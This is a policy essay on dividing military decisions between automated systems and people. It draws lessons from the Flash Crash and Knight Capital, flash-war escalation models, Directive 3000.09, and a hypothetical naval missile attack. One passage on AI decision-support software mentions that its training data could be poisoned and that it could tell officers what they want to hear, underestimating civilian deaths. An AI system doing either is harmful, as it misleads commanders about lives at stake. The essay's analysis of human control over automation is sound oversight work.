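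A government that delegates the authority to fire in advance accepts some number of mistakes, whether or not anyone calculates it. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic centre in a single week of July 1988, or about 92,000 a year at that rate. If one flight in 100,000 met a ship's criteria for an attacker, the delegation would endanger an airliner about once a year. Ministers can reduce that risk by closing airspace, moving ships or changing what crews assume about unidentified aircraft. They have to do so beforehand, because a crew that has detected an aircraft has no time to consult them.

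### How slow leaders can contain a fast mistake

After a shootdown, leaders usually have more time to decide than the crew had. Kennedy could wait a day because losing one plane did not stop the United States from responding later. Waiting would be much harder if leaders thought the shootdown was the start of an attack on their own missiles or command posts.

Believing that the other side made a mistake also helps leaders show restraint, but these cases don't show that it is necessary. Kennedy did not know why the Soviets had fired. Putin believed Turkey had acted deliberately and still chose economic penalties, perhaps because Turkey belonged to NATO. Doubt or fear of a wider war can be enough to hold leaders back, but neither is reliable if the other side keeps firing, as Kennedy's decision at 9 p.m. shows.

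Automated replies could remove the pause in which governments decide how to respond. If two air-defence networks each answered an attack within a minute, they could exchange ten strikes before ministers could meet. Governments can reduce this danger by delegating self-defence in advance but keeping decisions about retaliation for themselves. Retaliation, unlike stopping an incoming missile, can wait until the next day.

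The distinction is clear when a ship shoots down a missile, but less clear when an aircraft bombs the launcher that fired it. On 27 October McNamara recommended that US forces attack anyone who fired on the next day's reconnaissance planes. This would have protected later flights, but it would also have meant attacking Soviet troops.

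## Algorithmic trading as a model for dividing decisions

Investment firms already divide decisions by speed. People choose what to own and how much they can afford to lose, and software places the orders in fractions of a second. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has cited these markets to argue that governments could lose control of a war in which software on both sides reacts within seconds.

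Two failures show how the division can break down. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices plunged for a few minutes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

### One sale, thousands of orders

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell a million shares in a company, and investors normally trade five million of its shares a day. Selling them all in a single order would drive the price down, so the manager gives the sale to a broker's execution algorithm, a program that splits it into small orders. If each order is for 200 shares, the program has to place 5,000 of them, or about one every five seconds of the trading day.

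| Who | What they decide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fund manager | How much to sell, by when, and the lowest acceptable price | Before the sale, with changes during it |
| Execution algorithm | The size, price, moment and exchange for each small order | In fractions of a second |
| Broker | The limits on what any program may send | In advance |
| Exchange | The price movements that will pause trading | In advance |

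The manager can stop the sale by cancelling the rest of the order, the broker by disconnecting the program, and the exchange by pausing trading for everyone.

IR Impact's *What's happening to my stock?* describes a similar sale going badly. After 15 minutes the fund has sold only 5% of its order and the price is already down 2%, because other traders can spot the pattern in its small orders. The manager then has minutes to decide whether to slow down, stop or accept a worse price.

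The manager's aims resemble strategy, the sale resembles a campaign, and each small order resembles an engagement. Software places the orders much faster but doesn't finish the sale sooner, because a careful algorithm still has to wait for willing buyers to arrive.

### The Flash Crash

A mutual fund company used the algorithm behind the Flash Crash to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". This account comes from a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

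| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sale begins in an already volatile market |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The algorithm sells about 35,000 contracts as prices fall |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders fall below 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
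| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The volume rule helps explain the speed. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute, which is 9% of a market trading 30,000 a minute. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the algorithm will sell 5,400 in the next minute, even though no new buyer has appeared. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre notes that a sale that would normally have taken several hours took 20 minutes.

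This could happen without any malfunction in the fast traders' programs. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every account that traded the contract and found that the fastest traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. The firms that buy and resell within a day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

The full cause is still disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a CFTC official called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. CNAS concludes that several factors probably combined. Regulators could not settle the matter quickly even though they had records of every trade. After a clash between two armies' software, each government would have only its own records and perhaps an hour to decide what had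 happened.

The pause lasted five seconds, too short for people to discuss anything. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened with an auction, as it does each day. The pause probably helped because buyers' programs could respond to the low price before more sales pushed it lower. But the pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares went on falling.

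### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fault at Knight lay within one firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program that took a customer's order, called the parent, and sent out smaller child orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight had stopped using an old function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

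In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and on the eighth server the setting still switched it on.

| Time, 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends the first of 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server sends child orders without stopping |
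| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven good servers, which spreads the fault to them |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

People were supervising the trading throughout. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million. Knight exceeded it by a factor of more than 3,000 because nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.

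Regulators had already required such a connection. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that brokers must have controls to block mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm complied. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other programs could send bad orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

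### Checks, pauses and kill switches

US markets now rely on several layers of protection.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each order | Rejects orders that are too large, badly priced, duplicated or beyond the firm's financial limits | Broker |
| Price limit on one share | Pauses trading in a share whose price moves too fast | Exchange |
| Market-wide halt | Stops all share trading after a large fall in the S&P 500 | Exchanges |
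| Kill switch | Disconnects a faulty program | Broker or exchange |

The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987, and regulators added pauses for single shares in response to the Flash Crash of 2010.

The safeguards have worked unevenly. CNAS reports that rapid price falls triggered a handful of trading pauses on an average day and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. That total is hard to interpret because each pause may have prevented trades at absurd prices but also left investors unable to trade.

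A pause is much more useful for correcting a mistake than for changing what people want to do. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell far enough to halt the whole market on four separate days, each time for the planned 15 minutes. Despite the halt on 16 March, the index closed about 12% down that day because investors had real reasons to sell.

Checks on orders before they reach the market can also fail in part. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to an execution algorithm. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and European markets had briefly dropped. The algorithm was spreading the sale over the day, which limited the damage because the trader could still stop most of it.

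### The fear of a flash war

Scharre gives a short version of the military analogy in Foreign Policy (2018). He writes that regulators can take a share offline if its price moves too quickly, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes", and a "flash war" would be disastrous. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compares future commanders to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot intervene in each play.

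The longer CNAS argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next, operators have no time to work out what is wrong. In war, an opponent also hides its software and tries to deceive yours. Copies of one program can also all make the same mistake at once, which thousands of people are unlikely to do.

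Competition then discourages either side from slowing down. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) writes that states may automate more and more to keep up with rivals, until their forces act faster than political leaders can decide. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the result as an error that sets off a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for anyone to stop.

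Speed matters because it determines how long governments have to stop an escalating exchange. Suppose the two sides' software answers each attack with an average of *r* attacks, so that one mistaken attack leads to *r*ⁿ attacks in round *n*. The exchange dies out if *r* is 0.5, but if *r* is 2, the tenth round contains 1,024 attacks. Governments have more than a week to intervene before that round if there is one round a day, but less than ten minutes if there is one a minute. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that feedback loops can calm a system or destabilize it, and that flash crashes stand out for their speed.

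A flash war may not require fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, imagine a war in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton warn that commanders under time pressure may adopt the software's advice. They add that involving a person does not guarantee restraint, since people made the Flash Crash worse by selling their own shares as prices fell.

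*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the US defence research organization CNA, is more sceptical. It argues that common fears ignore the larger process in which armed forces use weapons, and rates the practical risk as low. That process includes slow steps, such as the day President Kennedy took before deciding how to respond to the loss of a U-2 over Cuba. CNA's low estimate holds only as long as governments keep those steps.

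### Where markets and wars differ

Exchanges can pause every trader at the same moment, so nobody loses by stopping first, but no authority can do that to two armies. Scharre points out that a financial regulator can force competitors to cooperate, while states must arrange any cooperation themselves.

An exchange builds its rules into the software that completes each trade, so it can refuse forbidden trades. War also has shared rules, including the law of armed conflict, but no equivalent system can block a forbidden missile strike, and courts usually apply the rules long after the event.

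Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did after the Flash Crash for many of those at the most extreme prices. This protection has limits, as Knight's loss shows, but even Knight could resell its unwanted shares. A strike that kills people cannot be undone, even with compensation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same contrast, noting that market crashes "only affect money".

The most important difference between markets and war may be that markets have a built-in correction after a sudden fall. When a share becomes absurdly cheap, buyers expecting a profit push its price back up, which is one reason the E-mini recovered within half an hour. An attack has no such correction and often gives the other side a stronger reason to attack, so restraint has to come from fear, doubt or a deliberate choice.

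Automated war is safer than automated trading in one respect, because physical limits slow it down. Knight's software could trade 1,500 times a second because a trade moves only data. Aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, however fast the software is, and launchers run out of ammunition. A flash war is therefore most plausible in computer networks, or between missile forces already within range of each other. Two armies that must first drive to the front would leave much more time to intervene.

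### Safeguards that one side can adopt alone

A military can set limits in advance without its enemy's agreement. These limits must be connected to the weapons to work. Knight had a limit, but its trading system did not enforce it. A useful military limit would stop a launcher from firing once it had used its allowance, until an officer renewed the allowance.

The right allowance depends on the task. A low limit could leave a base exposed to a mass drone attack while its crew waits for renewal. A low limit is better suited to attacks on enemy territory, which can usually be delayed with less harm.

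Forces could also compare what goes into a system with what comes out. Knight had no check that would have detected 212 orders turning into millions. A targeting network could block any strike order that did not match a target a person had approved, and stop if it produced more orders than approvals. This would catch duplicated or runaway orders, but not a mistaken target that somebody had approved.

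A military could also pause its own systems automatically, for example with software that suspends automated fire when one radar reports a mass attack that no other sensor can see. But people might then restart a system they don't understand. After the first of the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003, US forces kept the batteries on standby. According to CNAS, the second happened after a crew reacted to a false missile track by switching its battery to "ready" while the battery was in an automatic firing mode. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the good code. Crews therefore need to practise shutting down and restarting these systems under pressure, and somebody on duty needs clear authority to do it.

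### Pauses that need an enemy's agreement

A halt that binds both sides is much harder to arrange. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a treaty to build a circuit breaker into all military AI systems. The breaker would calculate an "escalation metric" from factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the metric rose too fast, the breaker would pause or reduce offensive operations on both sides, while surveillance continued.

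Brown and colleagues acknowledge that combat has no central authority to trigger the circuit breaker and that an aggressor might exploit it. For example, an attacker could seize an island in two hours with few troops, staying below the threshold, and then rely on the pause to delay a counter-attack. They want the metric to detect subtler aggression and to allow a proportionate defence. But the two governments would then have to agree on which side was defending, and they often dispute this.

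Compliance would also be difficult to check. The proposal's precedent is the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, whose inspectors can visit factories and count stockpiles. A military, however, could change its software minutes after inspectors left. A government that suspected this would be reluctant to let its own weapons pause.

Communication during a crisis has a similar weakness, because each side may have reason to lie. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought such a small attack made no sense and correctly reported a malfunction. CNAS notes that Soviet leaders could have asked Washington over the hotline, but they would have learned little from a denial, since the United States would also have denied a real attack.

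Scharre suggests starting with more modest steps, such as joint declarations, codes of conduct and openness about how each side tests its systems. Governments could also agree on limits that they can check without seeing each other's software. If two navies kept their ships 60 nautical miles further apart, an aircraft flying six nautical miles a minute would need another ten minutes to cross the gap, though a much faster missile would need less extra time. Each side could check the distance by radar.

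## Proposals to automate engagements and keep campaign and political decisions human

Keeping ships further apart gives people more time to decide. Other proposals would automate the combat decisions that have to be made too quickly for people, and settle in advance which decisions people should keep.

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, expects machines to take over tactical decisions while strategic ones "remain the domain of humans". It doesn't mention the operational level, where decisions are hardest to divide between machines and humans because campaign planning mixes routine calculations with choices about lives.

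Some writers would extend mission command to machines. People would set the aim and the limits, and the machine would choose the means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a future drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. According to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do all of this, though Russia has come closest.

The original reason for mission command also applies to drones. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, Prussian generals developed it mainly because 19th-century armies moved too fast and over too great a distance for anyone to direct a battle centrally. Today jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, and the drone must then act alone or fail.

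But mission command also relies on an understanding between people. Boyd compared a mission to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's aim in return for wide freedom. He thought the secret of the German system lay in "what's unstated" between officers. A lieutenant with orders to keep a road closed until noon would probably let an ambulance through, and would stop firing if a ceasefire began at eleven. A machine would do the same only if somebody had foreseen the case or it could work out what its commander wanted. The article therefore calls for ways to intervene, criteria for aborting an action, and a clear boundary between human and machine authority. It adds that a court can punish a commander but not a robot.

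In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed legal limits that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended restricting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. A commander can check two square kilometres of sea for fishing boats before releasing a weapon for half an hour, but a check before release is of little use if the weapon will search a whole coast for a week.

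### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). Officials presented the 2023 version as a clarification rather than a major change (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

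The directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition does not mention levels of war. The directive permits such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

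The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before forces receive it. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

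Some defensive systems do not need the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists weapons that protect bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks" and weapons that defend vehicles and ships with people aboard. The exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons used against objects such as missiles. The directive therefore treats two tactical weapons differently according to their purpose, which a rule based only on the level of war would not do.

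A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which says that people routinely confuse the categories of weapon. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

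Congress has enacted a provision on notification when officials waive the directive's requirements, summarized in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In June a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would write the directive's reviews into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. To make the phrase more specific, the bill would require supervision, a way to stop the system, records of how it selected targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that is supposed to test it.

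### Decision-support systems outside the directive

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that recommends targets to people. The directive would apply to a drone that finds a truck, identifies it as a missile launcher and attacks it without human approval. If software identifies the same truck and an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, the directive would not apply to the software, even though the officer may have added very little to the decision.

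According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, policymakers have paid these systems little attention because they assume that human approval preserves human judgement. But the software has already chosen and ranked the options before a person sees them. The Washington Institute reports that in the Iran war, Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning to the Maven Smart System, so the software did more than search images.

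Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways such a system could fail. An enemy might corrupt its training data. A system trained to follow existing doctrine might do badly against an enemy with unusual tactics, and one that produces the answers officers want might underestimate civilian deaths. Researchers have seen these kinds of failure in experiments with advanced models, which is weaker evidence than finding them in a military system. The memo recommends naming one person who is accountable for each engagement, keeping readable records of the software's reasoning, and having lawyers review the software as a means of warfare.

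CSIS argues that officials apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, and should also apply it to software that commands many of them. But its proposed definition still covers only an agent that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so even an officer's brief approval could keep a decision-support system outside it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's definition would cover such a system.

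Strikes that rely on such software must still comply with the law of war, and the Pentagon has general guidelines for all its AI. However, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report show* (Eisner, 2026) reports an October finding by the congressional watchdog that projects do not always follow those guidelines closely. In April, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

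### The case for dividing decisions by level

Missile defence gives the best reason to let machines fight some engagements. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. If *h*₁ is the height of a ship's radar in metres and *h*₂ the height of the missile, the radar can first see it at a distance in kilometres of about:

*d* = 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at five metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At three times that speed it takes 31 seconds. In 92 seconds, an officer who spends 15 seconds on each missile can deal with at most six. An aircraft overhead might detect the missiles sooner, but a larger attack would use up that extra time.

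The division also suits political responsibility, because voters can usefully hold a government to account for entering or widening a war, but not for the choice of interceptor.

The American Security Project adds that automation increases commanders' "strategic bandwidth" by freeing them to work on more abstract problems. This works only where the same person used to do both jobs. A naval commander who no longer has to assign interceptors can think about why the enemy fired, but a defence minister never assigned them and so gains no time. Commanders may instead use the time they save to attack more targets.

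Automating routine decisions can also weaken the judgement it is meant to free up. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who keep deferring to software may lose the ability to assess a situation themselves. A commander who has never assigned interceptors by hand will be slower to notice when the software does it badly. Navies could maintain the skill with regular manual drills, but these would use up some of the time saved.

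### Johnson's argument that the effects will spread

Johnson argues against relying on a tactical limit, starting from the claim that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects". That claim is too strong if Matheny is right to judge that such effects are usually rare. But even rare effects can become common when a force fights many engagements. Suppose one engagement in 10,000 causes a crisis for the government. A force that fights one engagement a day would cause such a crisis about every 27 years. A force that strikes 340 targets a day, the US average in Iran, would cause one about every 29 days.

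This would be as true if people made all 340 decisions. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner while their ship's computer was tracking it correctly. Software might make fewer mistakes than people and still cause more crises. If it erred half as often but allowed ten times as many engagements, it would make five times as many mistakes. The link between tactics and strategy is therefore a better argument for limiting the number and kind of engagements than for having a person approve each one.

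Johnson also expects people under pressure to leave more of the thinking to software, and cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that software has power over people if it selects what they see without showing what it left out. This could affect even a government that allowed no AI in its own meetings. If a ship's software labels a radar track "hostile missile", officers will probably repeat the label in their reports. Ministers may then discuss how to answer a missile attack without asking whether there was one.

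Leaders depended on filtered reports long before AI, however. After the Vincennes shootdown, for example, Admiral Crowe gave the public false details. Software could even help by keeping the original radar track and listing the explanations it rejected, if the minister's staff have time to look at them. The public evidence for this part of the argument comes from targeting, exercises and experiments, and includes no case of AI misleading a cabinet in a real crisis.

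In Johnson's last step, rivals push each other to delegate more because each fears that the other will gain by acting first. Events in 2026 partly fit this. CSIS argues that Russia is learning from the autonomous drones it uses in Ukraine, and that for the United States "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the defence secretary may delegate powers to it if Congress does not legislate in time.

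Neither development gives software a political decision to make. The command's stated mission is mostly to build and use large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Johnson also quotes Boyd's view that decision cycles lengthen at higher levels, and that the faster rhythm of lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones. A war aim does not become obsolete in seconds because the enemy has fast drones. Governments face much more pressure to decide quickly when an attack could destroy their ability to respond later, as with missiles aimed at their command posts.

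Governments can also refuse to delegate decisions to AI. The Senate committee's bill would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill proposed to ban that. Under the committee's bill, a president could therefore keep the launch decision while software influenced the list of targets, which is the kind of influence Johnson describes.

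Johnson convincingly warns that calling a weapon tactical does not limit its effects to the tactical level. The argument helps less in choosing which decisions people should keep. Johnson emphasizes better training for officers at every level, but training would not extend the 92 seconds they have.

### Four conditions for the division to hold

The objections to the division suggest four conditions under which it could work:

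1. Errors below stay limited. A mistaken engagement harms few people and does not set off further attacks.
2. People above can see the action and stop it in time. They can notice a problem, decide and get an order through before serious harm occurs.
3. Instructions given in advance fit the situation. The enemy, the surroundings and the political aim are still roughly what the people who wrote the orders expected.
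4. The opponent's pace does not force further delegation. Leaders can take the time they need without losing the forces or options they are deciding about.

A minister's ability to stop a mistake matters less if the mistake can do little harm. All four conditions can change during a crisis, so a government that checked them in peacetime would have to check them again.

### A naval task group under missile attack

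In this invented case, two governments dispute a group of islands but are not at war. One has sent a task group of four warships, whose orders are two months old. The ships' software is allowed to shoot down missiles while an officer watches. It can also locate a launcher on the coast and fire a missile back within a minute. One morning, twelve missiles come over the horizon.

| Level | Who decides | Decision | Time |
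|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Ship's software, under an officer's supervision | Which interceptors to fire | 92 seconds until impact |
| Tactical | Task group commander | Whether to stay or withdraw | About 10 minutes |
| Operational | Regional headquarters | Who fired, and whether to send more ships | About an hour |
| Strategic | Government | Whether to strike back | At least 3 hours |

The division works well for shooting down the missiles. The software fires only at objects that approach below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. Airliners fly too high and helicopters too slowly to meet those criteria. A friendly jet at low altitude could meet them, so the commander keeps aircraft out of that area. The software may use 24 interceptors, two for each missile, before an officer has to renew its allowance, much as brokers now build limits into their trading programs. The officer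 can switch it off within seconds. The government cannot do so that quickly, but it has little need to, because the missiles are just as dangerous as they were two months ago and the old orders still fit.

Automatic return fire fails most of the same tests. The launcher is 100 kilometres from the ship, beside a fishing village, and the ship's missile would reach it in under six minutes. The strike could kill villagers and start a war before any minister had joined a call. The order that allows return fire is also out of date, because it was written for a militia that had been firing rockets at merchant ships, and this launcher belongs to a state with a large army. Similarly, Turkey's rule for Syrian aircraft came to apply to a Russian bomber.

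The enemy's pace makes waiting harder. The launchers drive away ten minutes after firing, so the commander wants advance permission to hit them. The group has 96 interceptors and needs 24 to defeat each wave. If a new wave comes every 30 minutes, the ships will have no interceptors left when the fifth arrives after two hours. Ministers need at least three hours, so the commander will have a strong case for returning fire without them.

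Decisions made before the attack could give the ministers that extra hour. Another 48 interceptors would defeat two more waves and protect the group until the three-hour mark. The ships could also leave. If they are 36 nautical miles inside the launchers' range and sail at 30 knots, they will be out of range after 72 minutes, having used 72 interceptors. Leaving would make the islands unprotected, which the government may consider worse than a strike on the launchers. Ministers should decide which they prefer before they choose where to station the ships.

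### Dividing by reversibility or stakes

Shooting down incoming missiles and firing back are both tactical decisions, made on the same ship within the same few minutes. A rule based on the level of war treats them alike, so another criterion might work better.

| Action | Level | Can people undo it? | Likely harm if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at a suspected missile over empty sea | Tactical | No | A wasted interceptor |
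| Striking a launcher on another state's coast | Tactical | No | Deaths, and perhaps a war |
| Rescheduling tanker flights | Operational | Usually | Delayed missions |
| Putting missile forces on alert | Strategic | Yes, unless the enemy reacts first | An enemy attack made in fear |

If machines could take only reversible decisions, they could reschedule the tankers, although that is operational work, and they could put missile forces on alert. They could not shoot down missiles. Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on the opponent, who may attack before anyone cancels the alert.

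Dividing by stakes sorts these four actions better. Machines could shoot down the missiles and reschedule the tankers, and people would decide on the other two. Several existing rules and proposals already divide decisions partly by stakes, including the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons, the Senate bill's nuclear clause, the Red Cross's proposed ban on machines that target people, and Annett's suggestion that people should approve each action when the risk of escalation is high.

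But someone has to estimate the stakes beforehand, often from the same data that could cause the mistake. At Minab, the target database listed a school as a military site, so a rule for low-risk military targets might have allowed the strike. The level of war still helps determine who should write the rules. A government can say which actions are too dangerous to automate, and a commander can set the area, duration and number of shots for the rest.

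### Slowing some decisions on purpose

A government could also require a delay before certain attacks. In the naval case, it might forbid any strike on the coast until the regional headquarters had taken its hour to find out who fired. The launcher would escape, but ministers could still choose another target later. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that a unit fired without its government's approval, waiting an hour to find out seems reasonable, as long as the missile defences can keep protecting the ships in the meantime.

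Another option is to limit the number of strikes to what people can properly review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to examine each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. If that means three 20-minute reviews per target, 340 targets a day require 340 hours of work, or 34 people on ten-hour shifts, which is a small staff for a major air campaign. A headquarters with only 17 reviewers must either halve the number of strikes or cut each review to ten minutes. Commanders could settle that choice before the war by ordering that strikes be reduced whenever there are too few reviewers.
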